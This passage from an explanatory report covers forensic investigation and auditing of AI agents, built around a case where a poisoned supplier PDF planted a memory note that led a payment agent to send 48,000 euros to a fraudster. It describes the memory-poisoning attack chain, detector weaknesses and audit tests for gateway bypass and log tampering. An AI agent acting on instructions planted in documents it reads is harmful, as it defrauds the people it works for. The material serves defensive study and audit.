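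Leong also tested whether a memory read followed by an email could be used to detect attacks. In sessions that all contained poisoned memory, this rule separated successful from failed attacks with a score of 0.956, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained classifier with 19 features scored 0.990. But the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, so almost every test session exactly matched one in the training data, and a lookup table also scored 0.990. When tested only on combinations it hadn't seen in training, the classifier did no better than always guessing "attack".

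More seriously, the pattern is also common in harmless sessions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and the detector catches all of them. If it also flags 24.7% of the harmless sessions, the lowest rate Leong measured, it will raise about 2,445 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of its alarms will be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company didn't solve this, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. The two checks together still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

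The pattern is still useful to an investigator who already knows that an attack took place, because it gives a short list of memory reads to examine. False alarms do much less harm in an investigation than in a system that monitors every session.

### Finding everything else the PDF affected

Once replay has confirmed the PDF as a cause, the investigator searches forward from it:

```
affected = {PDF}
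repeat:
    add every summary, note, message and action
    that has something in "affected" among its inputs
until a pass adds nothing new
```

For Dana's case, the search returns:

```
PDF, tag-310
  E-9038  R's summary
    E-9041  payment to ...7731
      P's report to Dana
  E-9039  R's note in long-term memory
```

If another agent had read the note during the eight days since the payment, its later work would appear under the note. Everything on the list descends from the PDF, but the PDF may not have affected all of it. With one tag for a whole prompt, the list could include every later action in the session. The investigator should start with payments, outgoing messages, deletions and changes to supplier records, and replay only those that look wrong.

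This search can't find a second PDF that the fraudster sent to a colleague, because that file has its own tag and probably a different hash. The investigator should also search all agents' records for the sender's address, the account number and passages from the PDF. A text search can also find copies that lost their tags.

The company should then quarantine R's note by moving it to a place where investigators can read it and agents can't. Deleting it would destroy evidence. The company should also quarantine any summary made from the note, and can rebuild the summary from the remaining sources. To check that nothing was missed, the investigator can use the method of RAGForensics, searching the memory for the supplier's bank details and removing bad entries until only sound ones come back. The investigator can also replay next month's payment. Even if none of 20 runs pays the fraudster,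 the true rate of fraudulent payments could still be as high as 14%, so the payment tool should also block the fraudster's account.

### Tracing the PDF to its sender

Tag-310 shows that the PDF arrived with an email from `billing@supplier.example` at 14:05:12. The mail server's records show which server delivered the email and whether it passed the checks on the sender's domain. If the email failed those checks, someone probably forged the address, and the investigator would next ask the company that runs the sending server. If the PDF had come through an upload page, the investigator would look for the account and network address used for the upload.

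If the email passed the checks, it probably came from the supplier's real mail system, and the investigator needs the supplier's sign-in records. An unfamiliar device or location shortly before 14:05 would suggest that someone broke into the mailbox. But the network address in those records may belong to a rented server or to another victim's computer, and only the provider or the police may be able to trace it further. The destination account is a separate lead, because the receiving bank should have identified its holder. That person may only have been passing the money on, however.

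If the supplier has already deleted its sign-in records, the investigator cannot trace the email past the mailbox, because neither the tag nor the replay can show who was using it. The investigator should name the mailbox as the source and record the author of the PDF as unknown.

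## Checking the records against audit tests and legal duties

Dana's investigator could trace the payment because the company had kept detailed records and the bank held a root from the same evening. A company can test its own records before an incident by having an auditor stage small, harmless incidents and check whether the records reveal them. It also needs to know which records the law requires and which personal data it may have to erase.

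### Seven tests and their pass conditions

The company and the auditor should agree on limits, such as the 60-second limit below, before testing starts. Otherwise the company could call any result a pass.

| Test | The company passes if | Weakness that a failure exposes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent instance and requester behind randomly chosen payments | The records identify both every time, without an administrator's help | Shared accounts, missing delegation chains, deleted identifiers | Whether someone had stolen the credential or hijacked the agent |
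| Alter, delete and reorder entries in copies of the log | Every changed copy fails a check against an outside root, and untouched copies pass | A chain that insiders can recompute | Whether the entries were true when the recorder wrote them |
| Remove the last entry | The loss shows once the next anchor is due | Truncation | Deletions before that anchor |
| Present two histories to two readers | The readers discover the conflict themselves within a day | Readers who never compare roots | Collusion between readers |
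| Make a call outside the gateway | The call fails, or an independent record contains it | Built-in tools, spare credentials, open network routes | Routes the auditor didn't try |
| Revoke a running agent | No call succeeds after 60 seconds | Long-lived tokens, cached permissions | Orders already in a queue, services outside the test |
| Plant a harmless marked document | The investigator finds every action it is known to have influenced | Tags lost in summaries or memory | Influence that left no recognisable trace |

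For the first test, the auditor should draw payments from the bank's records, not from P's log. A sample of 59 is a reasonable minimum. If the records failed for 5% of payments, the chance of all 59 succeeding would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If all 59 succeed, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 payments. The auditor should separately pick some payments by retired agents and scheduled jobs, since a random sample may contain few of them.

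If a sampled payment has an approval, the auditor should also check how quickly the person gave it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which undermines accountability. If Dana approved 40 payments in one minute, her approvals are weak evidence that she read the requests.

When changing entries, the auditor should recompute all the later hashes, as a competent insider would. The Flight Recorder's designers did not do this. The auditor should also use a checking program that the company didn't write, because the company's program might check only the final tag.

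To test whether truncation can be detected, the auditor can delete the newest entry 10 seconds, two minutes and six minutes after the recorder wrote it. If the company anchors its log every five minutes, the deletion at six minutes must always be detected. The earlier deletions may go unnoticed, and repeating them shows how long new entries actually remain open to undetected deletion.

The test with two histories needs a separate log and signing key, because two conflicting roots signed with the company's real key would look like proof of misconduct in a dispute.

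The auditor should test the gateway from P's real machine, because a test environment may have different network rules. A one-cent payment to the company's own account is enough for the test. The auditor can try the agent program's built-in tools first, then a direct connection to the payment tool, then an old API key.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from the Flight Recorder's goals. They suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment with remote attestation. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but a stolen attestation key or a route outside the protected gateway would still defeat the protection. More tests can't prove completeness either, because Zhao's proof applies to any action that no independent party records.

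The auditor can time a revocation by having a test copy of P make one harmless call per second to each service. The auditor revokes the copy just after it renews its credentials, which is the worst case, and notes the last call that each service accepts. With the lifetimes in Carleton's example, that call could come 65 minutes after the revocation. If the payment tool starts refusing calls after four seconds but the supplier register still accepts them after an hour, the register probably never received the revocation message. The auditor should repeat the test with R and with connections that were open before the revocation.

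The marked document could be an invoice from an invented supplier. It contains a unique code and an odd but harmless fact, for example that deliveries leave only from the north gate. The code tests whether tags survive exact copying, and the fact tests whether they survive paraphrase. The agents then work normally for two weeks, long enough for R to save a note and for P to use it.

Afterwards, an investigator who doesn't know where the text went traces it forward from its tag. The auditor separately searches the agents' outputs for the code and the fact, and replays doubtful actions without the document. Suppose the auditor finds eight affected actions, and the investigator's list of 20 includes seven of them. The company fails because its records missed one. The other 13 actions on the list may be there because the system tags too much, but some may be real effects that the auditor overlooked,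 so the auditor should replay a few of the 13 too.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the Act probably doesn't require Dana's company to keep logs for P, though it would for an agent that ranked job applicants.

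*Article 12*, in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

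aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The guide connects Article 12 with identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which for an agent would include files like the fraudulent PDF. That is a sensible reading, but the article itself mentions neither provenance tags nor delegation chains.

Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, requires providers, meaning those who develop a system and offer it or put it into service under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, also from the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, meaning organisations that use the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period, and financial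 institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

None of the three articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues also point out that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection. A company could apparently satisfy the wording with an ordinary database that its administrators can edit, though in a dispute that would be much weaker evidence than a tamper-evident log.

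The duties also don't apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It does not change the wording of the three articles. However, the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

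A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious whether giving an agent a new model or new standing instructions would count as a significant change. Recording the code and model versions in each log entry would at least show when the change took place.

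Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to protect the company itself. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, has five years after an infringement to impose a fine, so a company could lawfully delete logs that it later needs for its defence.

The amended Article 25 may help providers obtain records that other firms hold. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this agreement to get access to the model host's logs.

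### Logging standards and government guidance

Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Two logging standards are relevant to Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, according to ISO, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. By mid-2026 it was in the final production steps, which take up to seven weeks. The European draft prEN 18229-1, the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the different roles of the two standards and notes that neither was final in June. Dana's company can use them to plan its log format but shouldn't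 yet treat either as proof of compliance.

In the United States, NIST's identity project has gathered many comments but hasn't reached a demonstration. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by one of its co-authors. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback continuously. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists a draft project description among the steps to come. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term the project now uses for AI.)

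The NIST post, an early indication of where this is heading, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. This suits Dana's company, which controls its own agents. But consumer agents are harder, according to the post, because when a person shares a login with an agent, a business may be unable to tell which of them is acting.

The Australian government has added best-practice guidance on agents to its AI technical standard for government agencies. Under the guidance, agencies should define how long an agent's memory lasts, where its contents come from and when to delete them, and should secure the logs when they retire an agent. They should also keep auditable logs of the agent's reasoning. These reasoning logs give a reviewer useful leads but are only weak evidence of what caused an action.

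### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

A tamper-evident log can conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, and the amended AI Act leaves that right intact. Dana's log contains her name, the times she worked and the text of emails. If the company deleted an entry from the hash chain to comply with an erasure request, an auditor would find the same break that tampering causes.

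If the company keeps each entry's content encrypted outside the chain, it can destroy the key instead, and the chain will still verify. Whether the content is really gone depends on how the company made the key. The Flight Recorder derives its keys in two steps:

```
batch key   K_t     = HKDF(master secret, batch identifier)
entry key   k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event identifier)
```

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Deleting the key for one entry therefore erases nothing, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that erasure requires destroying or re-encrypting the batch key. But the first line of the derivation computes the batch key from the master secret, so anyone with that secret can recompute the batch key. Destroying a batch key would also make the other entries in the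 batch, typically 99, unreadable.

Dana's company should instead encrypt each entry's content with its own random key and keep the keys in a separate table. At 32 bytes per key, 10,000 calls a day would add 320 kilobytes of keys daily. To erase an entry, the company deletes the entry's key from the table and from every backup of the table. It should also log the erasure as a new event, so an investigator can tell the erased entry from a lost record.

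aiAuthZ takes a different approach. Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the database row, so the hash chain stays unbroken. The gateway encrypts content under a master key, however, so a copy in an old backup would remain readable to whoever holds that key. The company would have to clear the backups as well.

Either method leaves the entry's time, tool name and hash in place, and these might still identify Dana if she was the only person using P that afternoon. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on whether someone can link the remaining data to a person and on the company's retention policy.

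The company also has to avoid erasing evidence it needs. The GDPR makes an exception for data necessary for legal claims, so the company should suspend scheduled erasure of the relevant entries as soon as it learns of an incident.

### Showing an auditor a single entry

To let the bank's auditor read E-9041 and nothing else, the company would hand over the encrypted content, the entry's key, the event record and the Merkle proof. The auditor then:

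1. decrypts the content and computes its hash;
2. compares this with the hash in the event record;
3. uses the Merkle proof to compute the root, and compares it with the published one.

If both comparisons succeed, the auditor has the original content of an entry that was in the log when the company published the root. An auditor who only needs to check that the entry is intact can do the third step without the key, and learns nothing about the content.

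The auditor can't work out the other entries' keys from one entry's key, but a court could order the company to surrender the batch key, which opens the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as suitable for cooperative audits, not for compelled disclosure of everything. With random keys, no batch key exists, so the company could comply with an order for one entry by handing over only that entry's key, though a court could still demand the whole table.

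### How far the research lags

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported few tamper-evident traces and no benchmark for the complete provenance chain. Current benchmarks test parts of the chain, such as whether a source supports a claim or whether a tool call is safe. How much weight a buyer should give to the reported gaps depends on how Wang and colleagues looked for traces and benchmarks.

They began with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they had 71, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. They derived the finding about benchmarks by applying a fixed rule to their catalogue, so others can check it. But they coded the works without an independent second coder, and they warn that relevant work may exist outside their selection. They also advise more caution about their conclusions in the areas with the sharpest gaps, including runtime enforcement and observability,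 because preprints are concentrated there.

The survey describes published research, not company practice. It also predates the Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ, which both include hash-chained logs, so its finding about tamper evidence may be somewhat out of date. The missing benchmark is a more serious problem for buyers, because vendors can't offer a single score for the whole path from a document through memory to a payment. Until such a benchmark exists, the marked-document test is a modest substitute, although it covers only one company's agents.

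### Who pays when everyone accepts the facts

Suppose the company passes every test and nobody disputes its account of the payment. It could still end up in four separate disputes over the 48,000 euros:

| Dispute | What the records establish | What law or contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and company | The money went to a stranger's account | Whether the company must pay again if the instruction came from the supplier's own mailbox |
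| Company and bank | The order contained the account ending in 7731 | Whether the bank had to check the name on that account |
| Company and insurer | A false document led P to pay | Whether the policy covers the deception of software as well as people |
| Company and P's vendor | P acted on text from an outside file | Whether the vendor had promised protection against this |

The answers could differ between two companies with identical logs if their contracts or national laws differ. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the company acted carefully. E-9041 is strong evidence that it did not, because the approval request never showed Dana the account.

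The AI Act wouldn't resolve these disputes even if P were a high-risk system, because its logging articles specify what an organisation must record and keep, but not who bears the loss from a wrong payment. Dana's company should therefore use its contracts to settle who verifies new bank details, how long each side keeps its logs and which published root both sides will accept as evidence.
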